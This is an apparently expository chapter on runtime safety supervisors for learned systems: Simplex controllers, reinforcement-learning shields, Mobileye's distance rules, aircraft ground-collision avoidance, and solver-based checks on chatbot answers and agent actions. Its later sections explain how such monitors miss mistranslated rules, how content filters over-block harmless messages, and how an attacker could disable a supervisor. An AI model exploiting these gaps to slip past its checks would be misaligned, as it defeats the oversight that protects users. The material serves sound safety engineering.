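The safe controller can be simpler than the network because it doesn't have to do the network's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as fundamental to Simplex. Nobody can prove that a network will drive well through a city, but engineers may be able to prove that a much simpler program can stop the car. The two controllers should also work differently, because ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to faults that the copies share, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes. A second copy of the same network, for example, would probably misread the same image.

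The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover the machine, so engineers first have to find out which states allow recovery.

Nesti and colleagues did this for a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to an arm that a motor swings to keep the rod upright. The safe controller multiplies four measurements (two angles and two speeds) by fixed numbers. The team looked for a matrix P such that this controller can recover from every state x with xᵀPx < 1, much as in the stability proofs for fuzzy controllers. The value of xᵀPx serves as an instability index and is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1, and back to the network only when it falls below 0.1.

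The wide margin between the two thresholds stops the controllers from alternating rapidly, which can cause instability, as in the earlier example of two fuzzy-control rules. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that likewise returns control to the high-performance controller only once the system is safe and stable.

The monitor has to predict the next state, not just check the current one, so that it can switch before a dangerous command takes effect. If the index is 0.95 and the network's next command pushes it to 1.5, the pendulum may be beyond rescue before the monitor checks again. Nesti and colleagues explain this but left the prediction out, because the hardware had little time to spare and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They never saw this failure in extensive experiments, but their pendulum doesn't have the guarantee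 that Simplex can provide in principle.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

In one of the team's tests, somebody pushed the pendulum hard enough that the network began to lose control. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again.

The supervisor took less than 0.4 microseconds to calculate the index. A full control cycle, including running the network and communicating with it, took up to 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond limit. The monitor also checks whether the network's answers arrive on time, which is useful because ordinary operating systems and graphics processors can cause unpredictable delays.

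The team ran the network and the safety programs in separate virtual machines on one chip. Without this separation, an attacker who broke into the network's software might also be able to turn off the supervisor.

Their second machine was a small rover that drove through a laboratory corridor. Its network steered using distances from a laser scanner (lidar), while a camera looked for a code that marked the end of the course. The supervisor used only the lidar, because cameras are sensitive to lighting and measure distance less accurately. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

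- **Driving at a wall.** The team commanded the rover to drive forward at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. The supervisor slowed it in stages and it stopped before the wall.
- **A sudden obstacle.** Someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. It triggered a stop within one lidar cycle, which lasts 100 milliseconds.
- **A simulated attack.** The team doubled the network's speed commands, so that they reached 2 m/s instead of 1. The rover swerved more than usual, but the supervisor limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course.

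These tests show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but not how many accidents it prevents, because the team demonstrated single runs and did not count failures with and without the monitor.

The corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger safety zones at the sides would have stopped the rover constantly, so the team made those zones smaller. They justified this by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s, which the simulated attack then exceeded. The rover didn't crash, but one successful run doesn't show that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

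### How a shield finds the safe actions

A shield intervenes in single actions instead of handing over the whole machine. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one as follows:

1. Write down which states are unsafe, such as touching an obstacle.
2. Build a simplified model of what each action can lead to. It must include everything that the surroundings might do.
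3. Remove the unsafe states. Then remove every state from which the surroundings could force the system into a removed state, whatever the system does. Repeat this until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The third step makes the shield act early enough. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so this step also removes states in which the car is still on the road but can no longer stop in time.

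Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a standing obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. In general, a car at speed v can avoid the obstacle only if the gap is at least

0.5v + v²/10.

Suppose also that the supervisor checks the car every tenth of a second. Before it lets the network hold the car's speed, it has to make sure that the car could still stop in time if it started braking at the next check. The car will be 2 metres closer by then, so the gap must be at least 52 metres now. If the network requests an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car will also be moving slightly faster by the next check, and the minimum gap rises to 52.9 metres.

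| Gap now | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 52.5 m | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 51 m | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| 45 m | Too late | Too late | Too late: the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s |

At 51 metres, the supervisor replaces anything the network proposes with full braking. It has to intervene before 45 metres, because by then no rule can prevent the collision.

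Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a rule of the same form for a train that must not pass a certain point on the track. A train at position x with speed v may accelerate at rate A until the next check, at most T seconds away, only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

where B is its braking rate and e is the point it must not pass. The first terms give its position at the next check, and the last gives its braking distance from there. A theorem prover can show that a train that obeys the rule never passes e, however often the cycle repeats. Any learning method can then choose between the permitted actions, for instance to save energy.

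A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*). A post-shield also works with an already trained network that can't use such a list. But the network may never learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a post-shield must stay in place after training.

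### Violations and lost reward in simulation

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations. In one, a deep network learned to drive a car around a block without touching the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent broke neither of the two rules the team had set and scored about the same as it did without the shield.

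A shield does not lower the score in such tasks because the unsafe actions it blocks were already bad for the score. The result can be very different when unsafe actions can raise the score. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a task with a safe road and a road that earns a higher reward but on which the agent may slip into an unsafe state. Each road is 100 steps long.

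| Crossroads task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Shield that looks up to 75 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Shield that looks at least 100 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% |

The unshielded agent chose the dangerous road because the frequent rewards outweighed the training penalties for violations. A shield with a long lookahead eliminated the violations but reduced the reward by nearly half. With a shorter lookahead, the shield had no effect. A test that only checked whether a shield was installed would not have detected that failure.

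These shields are probabilistic, so they permit a small risk. The shield is designed to keep the chance of a violation within its lookahead below 5%. If no action meets this limit, it allows those closest in risk to the safest one. The agent is given which states can follow which, but not the probabilities. It estimates these from experience and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

In another task, the agent earned rewards for visiting points near a gravity well and had to avoid falling in. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

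| Steps the shield looks ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

There is a trade-off here between safety and reward, and someone has to choose the balance. More accurate probability estimates make the trade-off less severe. A shield that used the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, so about half of the reward lost at 100 steps was due to poor estimates rather than the danger itself.

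The shields didn't always produce a safe agent. In a task where one aircraft had to avoid another, 8.3% of episodes were still unsafe with the standard shield. Brorholt and colleagues think the agent first found an imperfect route and explored it thoroughly. Other routes then looked riskier only because the agent had less data about them, so the shield kept it on the imperfect one.

The shield didn't fully protect training either, because in 5% of steps the agent ignored it and picked a random action. Without these random actions, a cautious shield can stop the agent from ever discovering that an action is safe. They are acceptable in a simulator but would need another safeguard on a real road.

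### Small risks that add up

Small risks at each step add up over a journey, just as small errors in a world model do. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a limit on the total. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 1% and 100 steps, this limit is 63%. The true risk may be much lower, but the proof doesn't establish that.

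Their proof also assumes that the agent never reaches a state where the shield allows no action. Older shields avoid this by permitting the least dangerous action, but they lose the overall guarantee because that action may still be very dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating such a state as a warning that the machine should stop or return control to a person. This works for an aircraft taxiing on the ground, but an aircraft in the air can't stop.

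A shield that tolerates no risk can guarantee both that nothing unsafe happens and that it blocks no more actions than necessary. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds that a shield can't fully provide both guarantees once some risk is acceptable, so engineers have to decide which one to weaken.

### How cautious does a supervisor have to be?

A supervisor built on worst-case rules intervenes even when the worst case is unlikely. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for a simulated car at a junction without traffic lights. The shield must prevent a collision whatever a second car does, although it receives that car's position only after a delay. With longer delays, the shield intervened earlier and stayed active longer, even when the other driver did nothing dangerous. It also switched on and off repeatedly during a single approach, which a passenger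 would probably find unpleasant.

In the braking example, the outcome depends heavily on the braking rate the rule assumes. On a wet road the car might slow at only 4 m/s² and need 60 metres to stop. If the rule assumes 5 m/s² and begins braking at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A rule that assumes 4 m/s² makes the car brake earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry.

Feng and colleagues try to get around this by letting the supervisor learn. Their shield starts with cautious limits on how well the train responds to its controls, then measures the actual response and relaxes the rule as the estimate improves. They report no crashes in their experiments and an overhead of less than 15% of training time. The proof covers every set of limits the shield might use, so it doesn't have to be repeated while the train is running. But because measurements are noisy, the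 guarantee holds only with high probability.

The basic version also assumes that the train's response stays the same, so measurements from a dry track would be misleading if the next stretch were icy. Another version lets the slope of the track vary, as long as it changes no faster than a known rate. This is reasonable for railway slopes but may not hold for ice, which can begin abruptly.

Better communication between the two controllers can also reduce unnecessary switches. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one for this purpose. Passing information the other way as well is risky, because the safe controller must not come to depend on the network it is supposed to check.

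### Computing cost and the work of building a model

Most shields need little computation while the machine is running, because the hard calculation takes place beforehand and the machine only has to look up its current state in a table. Alshiekh and colleagues needed at most 2 seconds to compute the shields for their grid worlds and simulated car. Another of their examples, a water tank with a valve, required a model with only 602 states.

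Calculation time can rise quickly as the problem becomes more realistic. For the shield at the junction, each additional half-second of delay more than tripled it, from 1.5 seconds to 13, then 48, then 167. Brorholt and colleagues tested five tasks with between 202 and 2,000 states, and they identify re-estimating the model and updating the shield as the most computationally demanding part of their method. A city street has far more possible states, so engineers have to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety.

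Deciding what to leave out of the model takes expertise. Pranger and Könighofer say that researchers have studied shielding thoroughly but seldom use it, partly because the tools were awkward and partly because someone has to write the model in a specialist language. Their software connects shields to the standard tools for reinforcement learning and writes the models automatically for a family of small grid worlds. A person still has to write the model for any other environment. The need to write knowledge by hand also slowed Cyc and other expert systems, although a braking rule requires far less knowledge than everyday common sense does.

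### When the supervisor gets the wrong distance

Now suppose the obstacle is 45 metres away but the perception system reports 60. The table for the braking example then permits every action, including acceleration. If the error stays at 15 metres, the supervisor brakes when the true gap is about 35 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The guarantee fails because it was proved only for correct distances.

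Scarbro and colleagues address this problem for aircraft that use a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Their method replaces the network's single position estimate with a set of possible positions. The team measures the network's errors on labelled images that weren't used in training, and uses those errors to make the sets large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set.

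In the braking example, the network might output "45 to 62 metres" instead of "60 metres". The supervisor would use the 45 and brake at once. Braking then would still be too late here, but the supervisor would have braked earlier if the range had included the true distance from the beginning.

In the taxiing study, this reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that used only the network's single best estimate. The method is restrictive when the network is poor, because the sets are then large and few actions are safe for every position in them. At 99% coverage and ten images per second, the true position would still be outside the set about once every ten seconds on average. The 99% holds only if the new images resemble those used to measure the errors, so a test in clear weather doesn't establish the rate in fog.

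*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also takes past perception errors into account. It proves that the permitted actions are safe with at least a chosen probability if the network's true error rates lie within an assumed range. Both methods improve on the assumption of perfect perception by replacing it with a weaker one that engineers can test.

The rover's supervisor had its own sensor. If a camera network misses a dark lorry, a lidar may still detect it. *Synergistic Simplex* describes a line of work that applies Simplex to perception, in which a simple, verifiable method checks for obstacles that the network has missed. A separate sensor helps only if the two sensors don't fail together, and heavy rain or snow can affect both.

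Some hazards are missing from the model altogether, like the collision with a lorry in the earlier two-car example. Alshiekh and colleagues' calculation counts the system as having won if the surroundings do something the model rules out, so the shield offers no protection from then on. They reply that some model is unavoidable, because without one nobody could know which actions are dangerous. They are right, but this makes it important for the machine to detect when its model has failed.

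### Learned driving beside a conventional system

Carmakers have begun to use a version of this design. In January 2026 Nvidia presented driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a learned model does most of the driving and a conventional system runs in parallel as a safeguard. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a further component uses the learned model when confidence in it is high enough and otherwise switches to the conventional system.

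This resembles Simplex, but the switching rule matters a great deal. The pendulum's monitor switches according to whether the safe controller can still recover, regardless of the network's confidence. A switch based on confidence would fail whenever the network was confident and wrong. It is unclear from public descriptions how much the component relies on each kind of check.

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, gave the CLA five stars. This independent rating is based on crash tests and standard tests of driver assistance, which don't compare the learned model with and without the conventional system. The driver must also supervise the car at all times, so a low accident rate would partly reflect the driver's attention. For now, the CLA shows that a production car can use both driving systems, but not how many collisions the conventional one prevents.

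### Mobileye's rules for a safe distance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has published its rules in much more detail. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to a car ahead:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

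Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or more, while the car in front brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. When the gap falls below the minimum, the car behind has to brake at b or more until the gap is safe again.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and c = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², the distance rises to about 34 metres. If it can brake at only 6 m/s², the distance falls to about 21 metres. A company that wants its cars to fit into dense traffic therefore has a reason to assume that the car in front brakes weakly, so regulators need to check the assumed values as well as the formula.

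The name also reflects a limit of the rules. They aim to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident, but it can still be in one that someone else causes. For example, a stationary car that another driver hits from behind hasn't broken any rule. This limit is sensible, because no car can prevent every collision, but it means that people can still be injured when the car follows the rules.

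The proof behind the formula, which anyone can check, is evidence about the rule and not about Mobileye's cars.

### Automatic rescue in fighter aircraft

The strongest example outside a laboratory is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which supervises human pilots instead of networks. The US Air Force began to install it in F-16s in 2014. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented and fly into the ground, so the system takes over just before the aircraft would crash.

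The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started an emergency climb now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb and then returns control to the pilot. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the high-performance controller and the automatic recovery is the safe one.

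By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving at least ten pilots. The individual cases are persuasive because recordings show where the aircraft was heading when the system took over, although these are not results from a controlled trial.

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and might have switched off an overly cautious system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. As a result, it waits until almost the last moment to intervene.

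The case shows that an automatic override can save lives in fast, dangerous conditions, but it is weaker evidence for self-driving cars. The ground is stationary and mapped before the flight, and one manoeuvre is nearly always the right response. A car has to recognise pedestrians and vehicles as they appear, and swerving or braking can itself cause a collision.

### A neural network that doses insulin

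Insulin pumps have a similarly simple safe action, which is to stop delivering insulin when glucose is low. Kovatchev and colleagues tested a neural network as the controller in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024). They trained the network to imitate an existing controller that repeatedly predicts a person's glucose and calculates the best dose.

Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used both controllers in random order, for 20 hours each, in a hotel.

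| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range, 70–180 mg/dL | 86% | 87% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Given the same inputs, the two controllers' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour, and the network needed about one-sixth as much computation. Nobody had a serious adverse event.

The trial shows that a network can closely reproduce a controller that already works, which could be useful for small devices, but it was much too short to establish safety. Fifteen people using the network for 20 hours each adds up to 12.5 days, so even with no serious events, the true rate could be as high as one every four days at 95% confidence. The average difference in dose is also a poor guide to the largest difference, because a network could match the original almost all the time and still recommend a dangerous dose for an unusual pattern of readings.

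To protect against that rare dose, a separate program could enforce fixed limits, capping the amount of insulin per hour and suspending delivery when glucose falls below a threshold, whatever the network recommends. The trial can't show how much such limits contribute, because it compared the network with the controller it imitates rather than comparing the network with and without limits. A cap would also have to allow enough insulin for a large meal, and that much can be dangerous for someone who hasn't eaten.

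Here the original controller could also act as the supervisor. A program could run it alongside the network and reject any network dose that differed too much from the controller's. This would lose the saving in computation, but it would catch errors the network made in imitating the controller. It wouldn't catch errors the network had copied from the controller, or those caused by a faulty glucose sensor that gave both the same wrong reading.

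## Checking language models against written rules and facts

A safety supervisor for a car or an insulin pump compares numbers with limits. A language model produces sentences, which must be translated into logic before a checker can compare them with a rule. Another language model usually does this translation, and mistakes at this step can invalidate the check.

### A refund policy as logic

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about this policy: "Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery if the product is unopened." The usual check has four steps:

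1. **Translate the policy.** A language model turns the policy into variables and rules before the chatbot goes into use. Here the variables are *days* (since delivery), *opened* and *refund*, and the rule is: refund IF AND ONLY IF (days ≤ 30 AND NOT opened).
2. **Translate the answer.** Each time the chatbot answers a customer, a language model separates the answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a claim.
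3. **Run a solver.** The solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It combines the policy and the premises first with the claim and then with the claim's opposite.
4. **Return the result.** If the opposite can't be true, the claim follows from the policy. If the claim itself can't be true, it contradicts the policy. If either could be true, the policy and the premises don't settle the matter.

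| Chatbot's answer | Premises | Can "refund" be true? | Can "no refund" be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It arrived 12 days ago and is still sealed, so you can get a refund." | days = 12, not opened | Yes | No | Follows |
| "You opened it, but it arrived only 12 days ago, so you can get a refund." | days = 12, opened | No | Yes | Contradicts |
| "It arrived 12 days ago, so you can get a refund." | days = 12 | Yes, if unopened | Yes, if opened | Undetermined |

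In the third case, the solver can return both scenarios, and the chatbot can use them to add the missing condition or ask the customer about it.

Even this short policy can be translated in two ways, because it states when customers can get a refund but doesn't explicitly rule out refunds in other cases. If the translator writes IF instead of IF AND ONLY IF, the second answer becomes undetermined, because no rule then forbids a refund for an opened product. Most readers would take the policy to exclude such refunds, but someone at the shop has to confirm this.

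### A mistranslation that the solver can't notice

If the language model writes OR where the policy means AND, the rule becomes `refund IF AND ONLY IF (days ≤ 30 OR NOT opened)`.

| Customer | Correct rule | Mistranslated rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days, unopened | Refund | Refund |
| 45 days, opened | No refund | No refund |
| 45 days, unopened | No refund | Refund |
| 12 days, opened | No refund | Refund |

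The mistranslated rule is well-formed logic, so the solver reports no error. If the shop tests only the first two customers, it gets the right result both times. Later the chatbot promises a refund to someone whose sealed product arrived 45 days ago, and the solver wrongly confirms that the promise follows from the policy.

This kind of error is common. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 translations that language models had made of 197 problems, and compared each with a reference translation. In 260 cases, the solver gave the same verdict for both although they had different meanings. A typical error is to write "less than" for "greater than". The team points out that a check based only on the solver's verdict can't distinguish such a translation from a correct one any better than a coin toss. (The 950 exclude translations that the solver couldn't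 process at all, so 260 in 950 is not an overall error rate.)

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that works this way. Its researchers first described the method in Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A later version by An, Bayless and colleagues, with the same title, gives detailed results.

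To catch mistranslations, the service has three language models translate each answer separately. A solver then compares the translations by meaning rather than wording. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three agree, and otherwise reports that the answer is ambiguous.

An and colleagues use an invented park to show what the solver adds. Admission is $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each. Each credit covers $1 of admission, and credits can cover up to half the admission price, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

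- **Without credits,** admission costs 37.50 × 0.6 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is too much.
- **With 15 credits,** admission costs 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.13. The credits cover $15 of this and cost $9, and the visitor pays the other $23.13 in cash. The total is $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which is enough.

The solver found the second option and reported that the answer "no" doesn't follow from the policy. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted that answer.

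### How often the service approved wrong answers

For their main test, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents with answers written by people. They kept 377 correct answers and added or adapted others to get 186 that a checker should not approve, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. Each method judged all 563 answers three times, making 1,689 decisions per method. Nobody had corrected the translated policies by hand.

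| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 5.6% |
| Amazon's checks, two of three agree | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 6.8% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 7.6% |
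| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 7.3% |
| LINC, an older logic-based method | 1 | 75 (6.6%) | 1.3% |

An and colleagues' main result is that Amazon's service exceeds 99% "soundness", the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals (here 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%). A checker that never approved anything would score 100%, and one that approved answers at random, at the same rate as Amazon's service, would score about 96.5%. The researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards withholding approval, so they also report the share of correct answers approved.

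The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and withheld approval from 1,510 of the 1,689 answers overall. A company can have the chatbot revise those answers or pass them to a person, and An and colleagues argue that this is better than giving customers wrong information. Of the answers the service approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for a single language model that approved almost four times as many correct answers. The logic had a modest advantage in this test, but the 10 wrong approvals may come from as few as four different answers, because each answer was judged three times.

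Nearly all the researchers worked for Amazon. Their extended test set is not public, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The researchers note that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

Amazon advertises a much higher accuracy than the 42.4% the service achieved overall in the paper's test. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service without describing any test behind the 99% figure. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". In the paper's test, the service recognised about one in seven correct answers, although a customer would reasonably expect it to recognise nearly all of them.

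### What people add by correcting the rules

Some translation errors show up in the solver's output. In one case, An and colleagues used a language model to translate an airline's refund policy into rules. The policy denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later part makes exceptions, such as for passengers the airline refused to let board. The model turned both parts into rules without exceptions. When a test question described such a passenger, the solver reported that the situation was impossible and identified the two conflicting rules.

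Correcting this policy took several hours of human work. On 62 test answers, the number of wrong answers approved fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. This is encouraging, but only 18 of the answers were wrong, so the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules, and had set aside only about a third of the questions.

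A long document could take much more work. One of 274 pages produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. The service can display the rules in structured English and generate test cases, but a person still has to decide what the policy means. For instance, the airline's policy offers a refund after a five-hour delay but is unclear about whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

The service can also help a chatbot improve its answers. In a test with policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the service approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. The chatbot revised its answers using the service's own advice, so the increase doesn't show that all the newly approved answers were right. Better evidence comes from 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents. After up to ten rounds, the service approved an answer to only one of them, while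 three language-model judges approved answers to nine.

An approval covers only what the policy's variables describe. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they may hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may approve the claim. The service also only returns findings and doesn't block anything itself, so the company's own software has to act on them.

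### Other ways to catch a mistranslation

Several translations of a rule can agree and still be wrong if they all make the same mistake. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett try a different check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't equivalent, another step tries to find and repair the faulty translation.

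The team tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, 45% to 66% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. With the full repair method, 78% to 95% passed. But a separate language model flagged about 16% of the passing rules as having changed meaning, compared with 28% of those that failed. That model is unreliable on legal text, so these last two figures are rough.

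A wrong translation can pass. For example, if the first translation of the refund policy counts the 30 days from purchase instead of delivery, the English version will read "within 30 days of purchase", and the second translation will repeat the mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that an expert should review even the rules that pass before they are used in safety-critical systems.

Singh and colleagues trained a language model to estimate whether a translation is right. They measured how often it scored a random correct translation above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Their model scored 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five translations. On a different set of translations, a back-translation check scored only 0.578. About a third of the main test set used problem texts that also appeared in training, but the model still scored 0.955 without them. The model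 is a useful filter, but using it makes trust in a proof depend on a neural network's estimate.

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, make use of the fact that some translation errors are more dangerous than others. If a security rule is too strict, the system rejects some legitimate requests, but if it is too loose, the system lets in an attacker. One of their examples is the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A language model proposes several translations, and a solver sorts them by strictness:

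- Both sides prove their identity with certificates, and the request also carries a signed token for payments.
- Both sides prove their identity with certificates.
- The request includes any valid credential.

The method starts with a strict version of the rule and tries loosening it one step at a time. At each step, a language model checks whether the requests the looser version would newly admit still satisfy the original rule. If the model wrongly answers no, the final rule is stricter than necessary but still safe, so only a wrong yes can create a security hole.

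Experts reviewed the method's results for 20 AWS security rules and found all 20 safe. Choosing the most common translation instead gave unsafe results for five rules. Asking the same language model about each translation separately also gave five unsafe results, and for six more rules the model rejected every translation. With only 20 rules tested, the method's true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Acar and Goldweber also found at least three unsafe choices among 152 further statements. They examined only the cases that a language model had flagged, so there may be more.

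### Rules for content and for an agent's actions

Besides enforcing a shop's or airline's written policies, a chatbot's developer may also want to block harmful content in general. *R²-Guard* (2024) combines learned classifiers with hand-written rules about how categories of harm relate. Suppose one classifier gives a message a 70% chance of containing instructions for self-harm, while another gives it only a 40% chance of being unsafe. Since self-harm instructions are always unsafe, these estimates are inconsistent, and a strict rule would raise the second to at least 70%. R²-Guard gives its rules weights, so they influence the result without fully determining it.

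Its developers consider it more effective and harder to fool than filters that learn only from data, but people have to define the categories and the connections between them. The rules also depend on the classifiers, just as a driving rule depends on the camera. If every classifier misses a harmful message because of unusual wording, the rules cannot catch it either.

A content filter's false alarms matter as much as its successes, because most messages are harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million messages are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of these but also 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked messages are harmless. Making the filter less strict reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through.

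Rules are easier to apply to an agent, a language model that acts by calling tools such as a payment program. *AgentSpec* (2025) gives developers a small language for writing such rules. Each has three parts:

- **A trigger,** such as the agent being about to make a payment.
- **A condition,** such as the amount exceeding $500.
- **An enforcement,** such as asking the user to confirm.

Like the shields for physical machines, the program checks an action before it takes effect. The payment call already contains the amount as a number, so no language model has to translate it. The check is exact and takes only milliseconds.

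In tests, hand-written rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run computer code, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robots' rules, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only 71% of the risky actions. Writing the rules by hand therefore still seemed worthwhile with o1, a 2024 model.

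Developers also need to know how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete, since a rule could prevent every hazard by blocking every action. An exact check can still enforce a badly chosen rule. If the limit is $500 per payment, an agent could make two $400 payments without asking anyone, so the rule may need to limit the daily total instead.

Mistakes like this are hard to see in larger sets of rules, such as those that control who can access a company's cloud data. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, 2025) found that language models explain such rules fluently but can't reason about them precisely enough. The team's tool calculates which requests the rules allow and summarises them in readable form. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing rule changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the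 task.

### Clinical guidelines as text and as rules

Medicine has many written guidelines, and there are two ways to combine them with a language model. In retrieval, a program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the model's instructions. In enforcement, a separate program checks the model's recommendation against a rule and blocks it if the two conflict.

Retrieval can make a language model's answers much more accurate. In 2024, Kresevic and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on prepared questions about hepatitis C guidelines. The model answered 43% correctly on its own and 99% when the team supplied carefully formatted guidelines and tailored instructions. But the study did not measure patient outcomes, and the system had no check to stop the model from contradicting the guidelines.

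Supplying rules as text can have unpredictable effects. In experiments by An and colleagues, language-model judges made 26 wrong approvals when given the original document, 18 when given the translated rules instead, and 37 when given both.

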